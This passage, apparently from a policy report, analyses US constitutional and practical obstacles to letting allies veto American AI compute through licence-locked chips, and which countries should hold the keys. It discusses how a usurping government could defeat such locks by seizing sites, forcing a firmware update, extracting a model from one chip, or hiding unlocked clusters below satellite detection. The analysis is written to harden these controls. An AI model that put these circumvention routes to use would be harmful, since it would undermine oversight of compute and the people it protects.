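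An allied veto over private clusters would almost certainly need an Act of Congress. Roosevelt could secretly promise Churchill a veto because his own government held the bombs, but a president who made a similar promise today could not use it to force a chip company to build a lock into its chips. Congress could also repeal the Act later, even if a treaty backed the veto, because American courts follow a later statute over an earlier treaty when the two conflict.

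### Letting foreigners decide

The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving away its power to make laws, but Congress can leave a great deal to federal agencies if it sets an "intelligible principle" for them to follow. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court kept this test and upheld, by six votes to three, a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. Congress would have to give similar guidance for a veto over compute, and a short list of events that justify a refusal would probably help meet the test.

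The challengers also objected to the role of a private company that estimates how much the fund will need each quarter, complaining that the FCC rubber-stamped its figures. The Supreme Court did not think it mattered how often the agency agreed, because the figures could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". The Court contrasted a law it struck down in 1936, which let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry, with one it upheld in 1940, which let coal producers propose prices for an agency to approve.

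The rule against private delegation does not clearly apply to foreign governments, since they are not private companies. Whether they should get more or less freedom than the coal producers is unsettled. In 1936 the Supreme Court objected that the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the companies they regulated. An American developer could make the same complaint about an ally whose own AI companies would gain from a veto.

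If Congress did not mention the allies, a court would probably strike down the veto. The D.C. Circuit ruled in the telephone case that agencies may not delegate their decisions to outside bodies, "private or sovereign", without clear authority. Stephenson (2023), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, credits the opinion with clarifying a confusing area of law.

The court did allow outsiders to gather facts or give advice, and it said an agency may make its permit depend on somebody else's decision if the two decisions are reasonably connected. For example, federal managers of the Fire Island seashore in New York could require drivers to hold a permit from the neighbouring town. An American official who licensed data centres might try to require an allied signature in the same way. But the town had an obvious interest in local traffic, and an allied veto looks more like the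 FCC's scheme, which the court objected to because it handed over almost an entire decision.

Congress could avoid that problem by writing the allied signature into a statute. The closest domestic precedent is a federal law that lets the Interior Secretary allow gambling on some newly acquired tribal land only if the state's governor agrees. In the Western District of Wisconsin (2003), three tribes argued that requiring the governor's consent was an unlawful delegation and violated the Appointments Clause. The Seventh Circuit's *Lac Courte Oreilles Band of Lake Superior Chippewa Indians v. US* (2004) upheld the requirement. Justia records that a district court had earlier accepted similar arguments from other tribes, but the Ninth Circuit reversed it on that point in 1997.

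The Appointments Clause requires people who wield significant federal power to be appointed in a set way, usually by presidential nomination and Senate approval, and no British minister would qualify. Supporters of a veto would say that a keyholder, like a governor, only agrees or declines and holds no federal office. But a governor answers to American voters and occasionally decides about land in his own state, while an allied office would decide every month about computers across the country. The veto would be legally safer if Congress gave some keys to governors from both parties, although a captured federal government could pressure them more easily than it could pressure the Japanese government.

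The pesticide case is the nearest ruling on decisions by foreign governments. The treaty's members had asked each country to take its existing stocks into account before allowing new production, and an environmental group sued, arguing that American officials had not done so. The D.C. Circuit held that the members' decisions were political commitments that American courts could not enforce. As an example, it said that if the United States, Germany and France signed a treaty to save fuel and later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, nobody would say that American law had changed. The court said that treating such decisions as law would "raise serious constitutional questions", but it did not answer them.

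Scholars disagree about how to answer these questions, and their arguments do not bind the courts. Cotter (2008) argues that the ruling itself violated the separation of powers. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (Harvard Law Review, 2012) points out that the Montreal Protocol's parties could not have reached an agreement without delegating some decisions, so strict limits on delegation could prevent such agreements.

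A lock would make the pesticide ruling less important, since chips without a valid signature would stop working whether or not an American judge could enforce the refusal. But the chips' owner could ask a judge to declare the whole scheme unlawful and order American companies to stop installing the locks.

### Computers that belong to the armed forces

The president is commander-in-chief, and the Justice Department reads that power broadly. In 1996 Congress considered a bill to cut off money for American troops under United Nations control if the senior commander was a foreigner. The bill would have let the president waive the ban by certifying that national security required it and sending Congress a detailed report, normally 15 days in advance.

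The Justice Department's *Placing of United States Armed Forces Under United Nations* (1996) advised that a bill restricting United Nations command of American forces was unconstitutional, even with a presidential waiver, because the president alone chooses who commands those forces. The department's lawyers cited Woodrow Wilson's agreement to put American troops under the French general Ferdinand Foch in the First World War. They also thought foreign commanders would not hold federal office, which gives a little support to the argument that keyholders would not either.

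If the same reasoning applies to military computers, a president could let allies hold keys to them, but Congress could not make him do it. He could presumably take the keys back, too, so the allies' veto over military compute would restrain him only as long as he consented to it. Congress might not even be able to require him to explain himself before he overrode an allied refusal, since the opinion rejected a similar condition.

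The opinion is the executive branch's view of its own power and does not bind the courts. A judge might also distinguish buying a computer from choosing a commander. The Justice Department accepted that Congress can set general rules for the armed forces and grant or withhold their funding, so Congress could try funding only locked chips. This approach is plausible but untested, and a president might order military engineers to remove the locks after delivery.

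### What the owners would say in court

Private companies own most frontier clusters, and under Reid v. Covert (1957) a treaty could not take away their constitutional rights. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. A short shutdown would probably not automatically count as a taking, because the Supreme Court held in Tahoe-Sierra (2002) that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not. Judges would instead weigh the company's losses, what it could reasonably have expected when it invested, and the nature of the government's action. A company forced to fit locks to chips it already owned would have a better claim than one that bought new chips knowing about the lock.

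A company that won such a case would normally get money, but the veto would continue. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, stopping 100,000 of them for two weeks would cost about $67 million in lost rent. The federal government could afford that occasionally, but it would be compensating companies for a foreign government's decision.

The Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee might cause more trouble, because it generally entitles people to a fair procedure when the government deprives them of property. An allied cabinet could refuse a licence because of secret intelligence, without giving the owner a hearing. Congress could let the owner appeal to an American judge within days. But a judge who could overrule the allies would have the final say, and a captured government could concentrate its pressure on that judge.

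Developers would argue that training and running models is speech protected by the First Amendment, and that requiring a licence beforehand is a prior restraint, which American courts are especially reluctant to allow. Some lower courts have treated computer code as protected speech, but the Supreme Court does not appear to have decided whether running an AI model counts as speech.

A limit based only on the amount of computing would have the best chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge, because it would not depend on a model's output. Refusing to license a model because it produced propaganda would be much harder to defend, although propaganda might be what the allies were worried about. A captured government could not itself claim free speech rights, since the First Amendment protects people from the government, but a company loyal to that government could sue.

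### Three legal designs

Congress could give allies a binding veto, or it could require an American official to consider their advice before deciding. Alternatively, data centre operators could accept the lock by contract, perhaps because the suppliers of chipmaking machines demanded it. The table's rankings are inferences, since no court has considered any of these three arrangements for compute.

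| Design | Who decides | Legal risk | Resistance to a captured executive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding foreign veto | Allied governments | Highest | Strongest | A court could block it before anyone installs the locks |
| Contract with the operator | Allies, under agreed terms | Middle | Middle | It covers only operators that sign |
| Foreign advice | An American official | Lowest | Weakest | The official can ignore the advice |

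Allied advice is lawful because an American official keeps the final decision. It gives little protection for the same reason, since after a capture that official would probably be loyal to the usurper. Congress could make the advice somewhat more useful by requiring the official to publish any allied objection and wait 30 days before issuing a licence. This would warn the public and give honest officials time to resist, but it would not stop a determined president.

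A contract avoids most of the delegation and appointments problems because it transfers no federal power to a foreign government. A company that freely accepted the lock would also find it hard to argue that the lock took its property or restricted its speech. But if the federal government forced companies to sign, judges might treat the contract as a government rule.

A captured government could forbid new contracts and order companies to break existing ones, so the contracts alone would offer little protection. But the chips would still need a signature from abroad. The larger gap is that the contracts would not bind the armed forces or any company that refused to sign, so a usurper would look to them first for compute.

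A binding veto could cover every private cluster, and possibly military ones, but its opponents could raise nearly every constitutional argument against it. They would gain the most by suing early, because a ruling that struck down the law before manufacturers built the locks would leave the allies with no veto. Once the chips were running with their keys held abroad, the same ruling could not supply a signature that an ally withheld.

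Supporters of a veto might therefore do better to start with contracts and ask Congress for a law that expressly permits them. Such a law would be much easier to defend in court because it would not require anyone to obey a foreign government. It would also let Congress debate the idea in public before the locks spread.

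## Withdrawal, seizure and replacement of locked compute

Suppose enough allies refuse a licence because an American president has cancelled an election. The president can announce that the United States is leaving the treaty, but the chips will still stop when their current licence expires, because they check for a signature whether or not the treaty is in force. Escaping the legal commitment and running the chips without its allies are therefore separate problems for a captured government, and it may well get the chips running before it is legally free of the treaty.

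### Whether a president can leave alone

The Constitution sets out how the United States makes treaties but not how it leaves them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), presidents and Congress usually shared the decision in the nineteenth century, but presidents increasingly acted alone in the twentieth.

The only Supreme Court case on the question is Goldwater v. Carter (1979). President Carter had given a year's notice to end the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan, as the treaty allowed, and members of Congress led by Senator Barry Goldwater sued. The Court dismissed the case less than three weeks before the treaty ended, without deciding who was right. Four justices thought the president and Congress should settle the matter themselves. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought the suit premature because Congress as a body had not opposed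 Carter.

Congress has since opposed withdrawal from one treaty in advance. A 2023 law forbids the president to leave NATO unless two-thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes an Act (The Week, *Trump probably can’t quit NATO but he can wreck it*). It also bars spending federal money on a withdrawal. Marco Rubio, who was one of the law's two lead sponsors as a senator, was Secretary of State by April 2026 and was saying that Washington would have to re-examine its relations with NATO (Al-Monitor, 2026).

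The executive branch may not accept such a limit. In 2020 the Justice Department claimed for the first time that the president alone decides whether to leave a treaty and that Congress cannot restrict him. Congress had required 120 days' warning before the United States gave notice that it was leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed surveillance flights, but President Trump gave notice without waiting. According to the Congressional Research Service, the prevailing view among scholars is that a president may leave a treaty on his own if the treaty permits it and Congress has not forbidden it.

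PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute, sees a substantial possibility that judges would hear a challenge over NATO withdrawal, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that courts can resolve some disputes over foreign affairs powers. Finding someone entitled to sue could be harder, since a plaintiff must show a personal injury. Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* (2026) summarises a discussion in which legal experts suggested two groups of possible plaintiffs: Americans who work directly for NATO, perhaps fewer than 100 people, and small defence firms with NATO contracts. Congress considered authorising a lawsuit in the 2023 law, but the sponsors had to drop that clause to save the rest.

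A compute treaty would have one advantage over NATO's if Congress had passed an Act requiring American companies to fit the locks. A president cannot repeal a statute, so the Act would remain in force after the president withdrew from the treaty.

### What a notice period achieves

Most treaties require a country to give notice before it leaves, but the country can stop cooperating at once. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris climate agreement. Each exit needed a year's notice, but he told officials to stop paying the WHO and recall American staff without waiting, and declared that he would treat the climate withdrawal as effective immediately. The WHO has maintained that the United States never validly left, according to Brookings, because American law makes withdrawal conditional on paying outstanding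 dues. This may help a later president who wants to return, but it did not keep American staff at the WHO.

In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations and agreements, including the 1992 United Nations climate treaty, which the Senate had approved. He had not withdrawn from NATO by early November, although he said in April that he was "absolutely" considering it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026). The 2023 law may have helped keep the United States in NATO, though Trump had other reasons to stay.

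European governments worry more that Trump will weaken NATO from inside. Experts at Brookings heard that he could withhold appointments or block exercises and decisions. IBTimes UK's *NATO Fears Trump Could Turn Against European Allies if Republicans Lose Congress* adds that he could cut troops and common funding. A captured government could likewise stay in a compute treaty but stop paying for inspections and refuse visas to inspectors.

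North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons, shows what a notice period can achieve and how a government can avoid one. The treaty requires three months' notice, which North Korea gave on 12 March 1993 after inspectors demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites. It then negotiated with the United States and suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. A deal the following year froze its plutonium production for about eight years, though it secretly worked on enriching uranium.

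The second time, North Korea acted before it gave notice. In December 2002 it broke the seals on its nuclear plants and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, claiming it had already served almost all of the three months' notice in 1993. Other governments disputed this and have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

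The notice period helped in 1993 because North Korea was still willing to bargain. In 2003, the inspectors were gone before the legal argument began. Other countries had nearly four more years because North Korea still had to separate plutonium and build a bomb. A lock on compute is meant to create a similar technical delay, but the delay would probably be much shorter.

An American bill introduced in September 2026 uses a deadline differently. It would end any action to withdraw from NATO after 30 days unless Congress approved the withdrawal (Raufoglu, 2026, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*). If Congress did nothing, the United States would stay in NATO, at least in law. A similar clause in a compute statute would be useful because a frightened or divided legislature might fail to act.

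### Soldiers, engineers and the chip designer

A captured government could order a data centre's operator to ignore the allies' refusal. The order would work if the veto were only a contract, or if the off-switch relied on American staff to operate it. With operating licences, even an obedient operator could not produce the missing signature.

Seizing the building would not unlock the compute either, but soldiers would gain the machines, the staff and the freedom to keep inspectors out, so engineers could work on the locks undisturbed. A court could declare the seizure illegal, but the ruling might come after the engineers had broken the locks, and a usurper might ignore it. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later, which was fast for a major constitutional case, and he returned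 the mills at once.

The government could also compel the company that designed the chips to help. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused and challenged the order in court. The government dropped the case 41 days after the order, once an outside firm had unlocked the phone, so no higher court decided whether the government could force a company to defeat its own security. A captured government would have more ways to threaten a chip designer and its executives.

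Whether the designer could replace the lock depends on which keys it holds. If the lock is only firmware, and the chips accept any firmware the designer has signed, the designer can replace it with an ordinary update. This is a serious weakness of firmware-only locks, which are the quickest kind to build. Aarne and Petrie's design requires the approving governments' signatures on new firmware, so an American designer could share its knowledge of the chip but could not supply a valid signature.

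A usurper might only need to extract his best model from the locked chips. Those chips could keep the model encrypted so that it would not run anywhere else, leaving the unlocked chips with older models. But Aarne and Petrie warn that an attacker might extract a powerful model by compromising a single device. The model could then run on every unlocked chip in the country.

### Chips that never had a lock

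Every AI chip made before the locks existed would be available to a captured government unless somebody had removed or modified it. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips, based on manufacturers' records, followed by inspections and a recall of some chips to add the new security hardware. They expect the census to find most chips, because a few large companies own the great majority. They concede that nobody could conclusively prove that a government had no secret data centres, since it might make companies falsify their records.

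Recent estimates suggest that many chips could escape notice. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which put the number of frontier AI chips worldwide at 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch has matched only 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings, but it looked only for large sites. An inspectorate with legal powers would locate many more.

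Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A government could therefore split 30,000 unlocked H100s across four sites and keep each site below 10 megawatts. This would make training a new model less convenient than in one large cluster, but the sites could still run many copies of an existing model.

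The allies would have to count these chips before a crisis, while American officials were still cooperating. They could also insist that Congress cap the number of unlocked chips any company or agency may own. The armed forces would probably demand an exemption, and a usurper who commanded them would benefit most from it.

### Making new chips without locks

Aarne and Petrie argue that a state with its own chip industry could leave a system of locked rules only gradually, by starting to make unrestricted AI chips again, which would give other states time to react. They add that no state has a complete supply chain for frontier chips, and that governments could deliberately keep it that way.

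The argument holds up fairly well for now. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, has no rival of comparable scale in the advanced packaging that joins AI chips to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. If these suppliers stopped deliveries, an American government would find it very hard to replace many of its locked chips.

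The United States is better placed to withdraw than any other country. Its companies design the chips, so they could also design new ones without the lock. TSMC's factory in Arizona produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, although the chips were still packaged in Taiwan. Intel has advanced factories in Arizona and a packaging plant in New Mexico, and Micron, one of the three memory makers, is American. A captured government could seize all the plants in the United States, which could keep running until they ran short of foreign parts and chemicals.

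The long timeline also favours the United States. Ansari warns that hardware controls will take years to research and deploy, while the period in which a few firms dominate chipmaking is ending. On the estimates given earlier, enough locked chips would not be in use until the early 2030s. By then the United States may have built the parts of the chip supply chain that it now lacks at home.

The speed of exit also depends on where the lock is. If thousands of security circuits are spread through the chip, removing them requires a new design and a production run that takes several months. If the lock is a separate processor in a sealed case, a factory could leave it out, and any bare chips in a warehouse would already be unlocked. Separate processors are easier for allies to inspect, but they make the gradual exit faster.

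The allies must also be able to deter an exit. Aarne and Petrie model two rival blocs that each prefer winning an AI race to keeping the present balance of power, but fear that the race could end in catastrophe. In a simplified version of their calculation, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the present balance, losing and catastrophe are worth nothing, and breaking the agreement first gives a 75 per cent chance of winning. If no catastrophe happens, breaking the agreement first is worth 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.125 times the present balance, so an 11 per cent risk of catastrophe cancels the gain. A usurper who faces prison if he fails might value winning at five times the present balance, and the risk would then have to exceed 73 per cent to deter him. The model gives some reason to expect lawful governments to stay in an agreement, but much less reason to expect a usurper to do so.

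### When the lock takes effect

Suppose a captured government has 100,000 locked chips and 30,000 unlocked ones of equal power. Licences last 30 days, and once allies refuse to renew them, engineers need six months to bypass or replace the locks.

If the allies refuse just after a renewal, all 130,000 chips keep running for 30 days. For about five months after that, the government has only its unlocked chips, or 23 per cent of its former capacity, before it returns to full capacity. Over the six months it loses 15 million of 23.4 million chip-days, or 64 per cent.

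A power grab that needed three weeks at full capacity would finish before the lock had any effect, because the plotters would know their licence's renewal date and could begin the day after it. If they began on a random day instead, they would have at least 21 days left on the licence only 30 per cent of the time.

Shorter licences would slow the plotters down. Three weeks at full capacity is 2.73 million chip-days of work. With weekly licences, the plotters could do 910,000 chip-days in the first week, and the unlocked chips would need almost 61 more days to finish the rest. The whole job would take 68 days instead of 21.

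The table shows the drawbacks of this protection. The outage column assumes that operators renew on the last possible day and that signing fails for three days, starting at a random time. The last column reuses the earlier example, in which five allies each wrongly refuse 2 per cent of requests and it takes two refusals to stop the chips.

| Licence length | Time to finish the three-week job | Chance that the outage stops the chips | Chance of a wrongful shutdown each year |
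|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 21 days | 10% | 4.5% |
| 14 days | 44 days | 21% | 9.5% |
| 7 days | 68 days | 43% | 18% |
| 1 day | 88 days | 100% | 75% |

Operators could avoid many outages by renewing early, but every day of overlap would give plotters another day of full capacity. Weekly licences would also make hold-up worse, because an ally seeking a trade concession would have 52 opportunities a year to demand one instead of 12, and Washington would have only days to respond.

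Allies could reduce these drawbacks by issuing one-day licences from a signing computer that each cabinet authorises monthly, as described earlier. An ally that decided to refuse could then stop its signatures within a day, and its ministers would make only 12 routine decisions a year. If an ally were undecided, the plotters would still have up to 30 days before its mandate expired.

Reducing the number of unlocked chips would help more than shortening a weekly licence. If the government had only 5,000 unlocked chips, the same job under weekly licences would take a little over six months instead of 68 days, because the engineers would free the locked chips before the unlocked ones could finish. But a plot that needed no more than 30,000 chips from the start would not be delayed.

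The six-month figure is the least certain in the example. A careful usurper would start work on defeating the locks before he did anything that might provoke a refusal. If his engineers had a four-month head start and the allies refused just after a renewal, the lock would restrict him for only one month.

### How to use five months

A usurper with 23 per cent of his planned computing capacity would need people to do more of the work he had intended to give to AI. Officials, soldiers and police officers would have more time to refuse orders, leak information or resign. The delay would help very little if they all obeyed, or if the allies spent it arguing about whether to sign the next licence.

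The allies' most urgent task would be to lengthen the delay before unlocked chips can replace the locked ones. An embargo can slow the manufacture of replacements, though it does little to chips already in a data centre. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to stop deliveries of machine parts, chemicals and memory within days, so they would need to draft the export orders in advance. The allies should also share intelligence on hidden chips and agree not to sign separate deals, since each would be under heavy pressure to sign one.

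Five months could be enough for courts to rule on the withdrawal and any seizure, since the steel case took less than two. The experts at Brookings preferred that a court declare a president's withdrawal from NATO legally insufficient rather than issue an order against the president. A similar declaration about a compute treaty would give officials and engineers a lawful reason to refuse orders and let a later president maintain that the United States had never left the treaty, although a court could not force soldiers to leave a data centre.

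Congress can also act within five months if it has the votes. In 2021 the House impeached Trump a week after the attack on the Capitol, and the Senate acquitted him a month later. Removing a president requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and a captured government might keep the Senate from meeting.

Congress therefore has to do much of its work in advance. A compute statute could forbid federal spending on withdrawal or on breaking the locks, and protect engineers who refuse to help. It could also authorise either chamber to sue. The spending ban would strengthen such a suit, because the D.C. Circuit has recognised that the House can sue over money spent without its consent. Without these provisions, legislators could spend much of the five months establishing whether a court would hear their case.

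## Which allies should hold the keys

A lock that holds for five months is useful only if enough keyholders refuse to open it. The best keyholders would be stable democracies that can resist American threats, protect their signing keys, understand a licence request and decide on it within days. Ideally, they would also supply something the American chip industry could not easily replace. Washington would have to accept them, because the veto cannot begin without American agreement.

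An ally that holds a key should have Washington's trust and be able to resist its threats, but these requirements conflict. The United States most trusts allies whose military and intelligence services work closely with its own, and those allies tend to have the most to lose from a quarrel. Britain, for example, carries its nuclear warheads on Trident missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy, which maintains them in the state of Georgia. An American government would trust Britain with a key sooner than almost any other country, but someone who seized power in Washington could threaten to end this and other cooperation.

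American troops abroad create a similar dependence, though the United States also depends on the countries that host them. In May 2026, after Trump and Merz argued over the Iran war, the Pentagon announced that it would withdraw 5,000 troops from Germany, according to NDTV's *31 Bases, 68,000 Personnel*. European governments feared that total cuts might reach 25,000. The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) reports that by November they expected about 5,000, partly because Pentagon leaders had realised how much they relied on European bases to fight in the Middle East. A 2025 law also stops the Pentagon from cutting its forces in Europe below 76,000 troops without consulting allies and analysing the risks. Hosting a useful base therefore gives an ally some protection, but less against a usurper who cares more about securing power at home than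 about the Middle East.

### Forethought's founders

Forethought's joint AGI project would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which Forethought chose because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, whose role in making chips gives them hard power over AI. Forethought kept the list short because small groups agree faster. It concedes that the list is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks a broader one may not be feasible. It also suggests that the allies form a coalition before approaching Washington, to strengthen their bargaining position.

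Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips, but Forethought leaves it off the founding list so that China will be more likely to join as an ordinary member. Taiwan could apply on the same terms. Another reason to leave Taiwan out is that it could hardly use a veto to guard against domestic capture in the United States, because it depends on American weapons, and perhaps American forces, to deter a Chinese invasion.

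Forethought's reasons are sensible for choosing partners in a joint project, but they are little help in judging which governments would refuse an American president. According to USAFacts' *Where are US troops stationed?*, four of the eight allied founders (Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea) together hosted 73 per cent of active-duty American troops abroad in December 2025.

### Eight candidates

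The table compares six of Forethought's eight allied founders with France and Switzerland. The troop figures are for December 2025 and exclude temporary deployments. The trade figures are rounded shares of each country's goods exports in 2024. The democracy scores for 2025, from *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), run from 0 to 1 and combine the quality of elections with checks on the executive and respect for civil liberties.

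Cyber capacity is harder to compare. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, assesses countries' laws, technical measures, organisation, training and cooperation, but its 2024 index put 46 countries in the top tier, too many to help choose five keyholders. A government can also have good laws and still fail to protect its secrets, so the last column lists one recent failure for each country.

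| Candidate | US troops and guarantee | Exports going to the US | Role in making AI chips | Democracy score | A recent security failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 10,156; NATO | 16% | Processor designs | 0.69 | Attack on the pensions department, 2026 |
| Canada | Few; NATO | 75% | Small | 0.74 | Export-permit system breached, 2026 |
| Netherlands | Few; NATO | 5% | Lithography machines | 0.77 | Chinese malware on a defence network, 2023 |
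| Germany | 36,436; NATO | 10% | Mirrors and lasers for those machines | 0.78 | Russia recorded an air force call, 2024 |
| Japan | 54,288; bilateral treaty | 20% | Wafers, chemicals and equipment | 0.73 | Cyber agency's emails breached, 2022–23 |
| South Korea | 23,495; bilateral treaty | 19% | Fast memory | 0.74 | Fire at a government data centre, 2025 |
| France | Few; NATO | 8% | Small | 0.80 | Interior ministry's email breached, 2025 |
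| Switzerland | No bases; no treaty | 18% | Valves for chip factories | 0.84 | Federal files stolen from a supplier, 2023 |

Most differences in democracy scores are too small to matter, because each score has a standard deviation of about 0.05. Britain's score is the most worrying. It was 0.79 in 2015, according to Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy*, and Nord and colleagues now list Britain among the countries that have begun to autocratise. The scores rest on experts' judgements, and Pew notes that some academics criticise such ratings. Still, it is awkward that one of the allies Washington trusts most has the lowest score in the table.

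All eight countries have had a security failure, so the last column is not a reason to rule any of them out. A keyholder can also lose its systems without being attacked, as South Korea did in September 2025, when a fire shut down more than 600 government systems.

The allies also have little experience of running frontier AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known cluster of AI chips in South Korea, and all the large sites reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana. The allies could still recruit people who understand a licence request. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*.

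Abecassis and colleagues want mid-sized powers to build frontier models together, without the United States. Doing so would make any keyholder among them harder to threaten. They estimate that in October 2025 the other G7 countries had about 7 per cent as much AI compute as the United States. Keeping ministries and hospitals running through a dispute would take far less compute than building a frontier model. Brookings recommends stockpiling chips and using software that can move between suppliers, and either would make it easier for a keyholder to sustain a refusal.

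### Three ways to choose the group

Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, would be the easiest group for Washington to accept, and they could use their existing secure channels. But none of the four makes anything whose loss would hurt the American chip industry within months, and all of them rely heavily on American intelligence. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, until Ukraine accepted a proposed ceasefire. If one of the four refused a licence, it could likewise lose its best source on what was happening in Washington at the time it needed that information.

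The chip suppliers (the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea) could delay a usurper's replacement chips as well as refuse him a licence. But Japan and South Korea could not hurt the American chip industry without hurting their own companies, and they rely on American forces to deter China and North Korea.

A mixed group would include at least one country that depends less on Washington, such as France. France built its own nuclear weapons and controls them alone. It left NATO's military command in 1966 and expelled American forces, though it rejoined in 2009. In March 2003 it threatened to veto a United Nations resolution authorising the invasion of Iraq, and did not back down. This record of independence makes France a good keyholder, but it would also make Washington hard to persuade.

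Switzerland has the highest democracy score in the table and no American security guarantee to lose. But it is not a treaty ally, and its neutrality might make ministers reluctant to judge an American president. It is also vulnerable to trade pressure. In August 2025 the United States put a 39 per cent tariff on many Swiss goods. In November it agreed to cut the tariff to 15 per cent after Switzerland offered concessions that included $200 billion of investment by Swiss companies. Swiss security equipment has also been compromised before. From 1970 the CIA secretly part-owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to governments around the world.

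If it takes two refusals to stop the chips, a mixed group needs at least two independent members that could plausibly refuse under the same threat.

### Who signs inside each country

The decision should not belong to one person. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, and parliament voted it down within hours. If his office alone had held a key to American compute, a man attempting to seize power in Seoul would have been deciding whether somebody had done so in Washington. (South Korea's democracy recovered quickly, and V-Dem, which produces the scores in the table, recorded a significant improvement in 2025.)

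A better arrangement would have the cabinet decide each month and a technical agency keep the signing machine. The agency's director could serve a fixed term, as many central bank governors do, and refuse to sign if the cabinet had not followed the agreed procedure. A parliamentary committee with opposition members could see the same requests and force a debate. Washington would then have to persuade more people, but each country would also have more ways to block a lawful request by mistake.

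Washington could also pressure the officials personally. In August 2025 it sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, who said he then lost his accounts with American companies and the use of his bank cards. Several officials should therefore share the signing duty, and their government should promise in advance to cover their losses.

A country with coalition governments may be unable to use its key while parties negotiate a new one. After the March 2021 election, Dutch parties took 299 days to form a government, and the Dutch parliament can stop caretaker ministers from deciding subjects it considers controversial. Each keyholder would need a law that lets a caretaker cabinet either sign or refuse.

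### When the keyholder changes

A newly elected government should inherit the key, even if the other allies dislike it. France will elect a new president in April 2027, and the winner may not treat Washington as Emmanuel Macron has. The treaty could make an existing refusal harder to drop by keeping it in force until the ally's parliament votes to lift it. A new cabinet with a majority would win that vote, but it would have to explain itself in public first. The rule would also make a mistaken refusal slower to correct.

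A keyholder may also stop being a democracy. Hungary joined the European Union in 2004, and by 2025 its V-Dem score was only 0.32. A falling score is a good reason for the other allies to hold a review, but suspension should depend on the same clear events that would require a refusal in the American case, such as a cancelled election. If a fall of 0.10 over ten years had triggered suspension, Britain would have lost its key on the 2025 figures despite still holding free elections. Nord and colleagues explain that V-Dem recalculates every past score each year, so a country could also cross such a limit because of a revision.

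### Suspension without a reward for Washington

Forethought's draft treaty lets members vote on whether to exclude a country that wants to join, but it has no procedure for removing a founder. An allied veto would need such a procedure, and a badly designed one could undo the veto.

Suspending an ally should not lower the number of signatures the chips need to run. Suppose five allies hold keys and four must sign. France and the Netherlands refuse, so the chips stop. Washington then persuades the others to suspend France. If the rule changed to three signatures out of four, the three allies that had already signed could restart the chips. Keeping the requirement at four would let any one of the remaining allies stop the chips, which would give everyone a reason to fill the empty seat quickly.

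The treaty could name reserve keyholders in a fixed order, starting with Australia, for example, and manufacturers could install the reserves' public keys in the chips from the start. A reserve's key would work only after at least three of the remaining four allies signed an order activating it. The United States would have no vote and could not choose the most obedient candidate.

A usurper could still bully three allies into replacing a fourth. To prevent this, no ally's replacement should take effect within 90 days of a refusal by that ally. A keyholder that really had become a dictatorship could delay its own removal, but it could not stop the chips without a second refusal. A stolen key needs to be replaced faster, so the government it was stolen from should get a new one and keep its seat.

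### A group of five

Britain, France, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would make a reasonable group if refusals from any two of them could stop the chips. Each country has a different strength.

| Member | Failure it guards against | Where Washington could press it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Allies misread the technical evidence | Trident missiles and intelligence |
| France | Every ally fears losing American protection | Tariffs on the EU |
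| Netherlands | A usurper quickly replaces the locked chips | American parts for ASML's machines |
| Japan | A war in Europe makes European allies give in | American troops and tariffs |
| South Korea | Officials hesitate to call an elected president's power grab a coup | American troops and tariffs |

Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, so it could help the other allies interpret a request. South Korean officials have recently seen an elected president try to rule by force, which may make them quicker to recognise another attempt.

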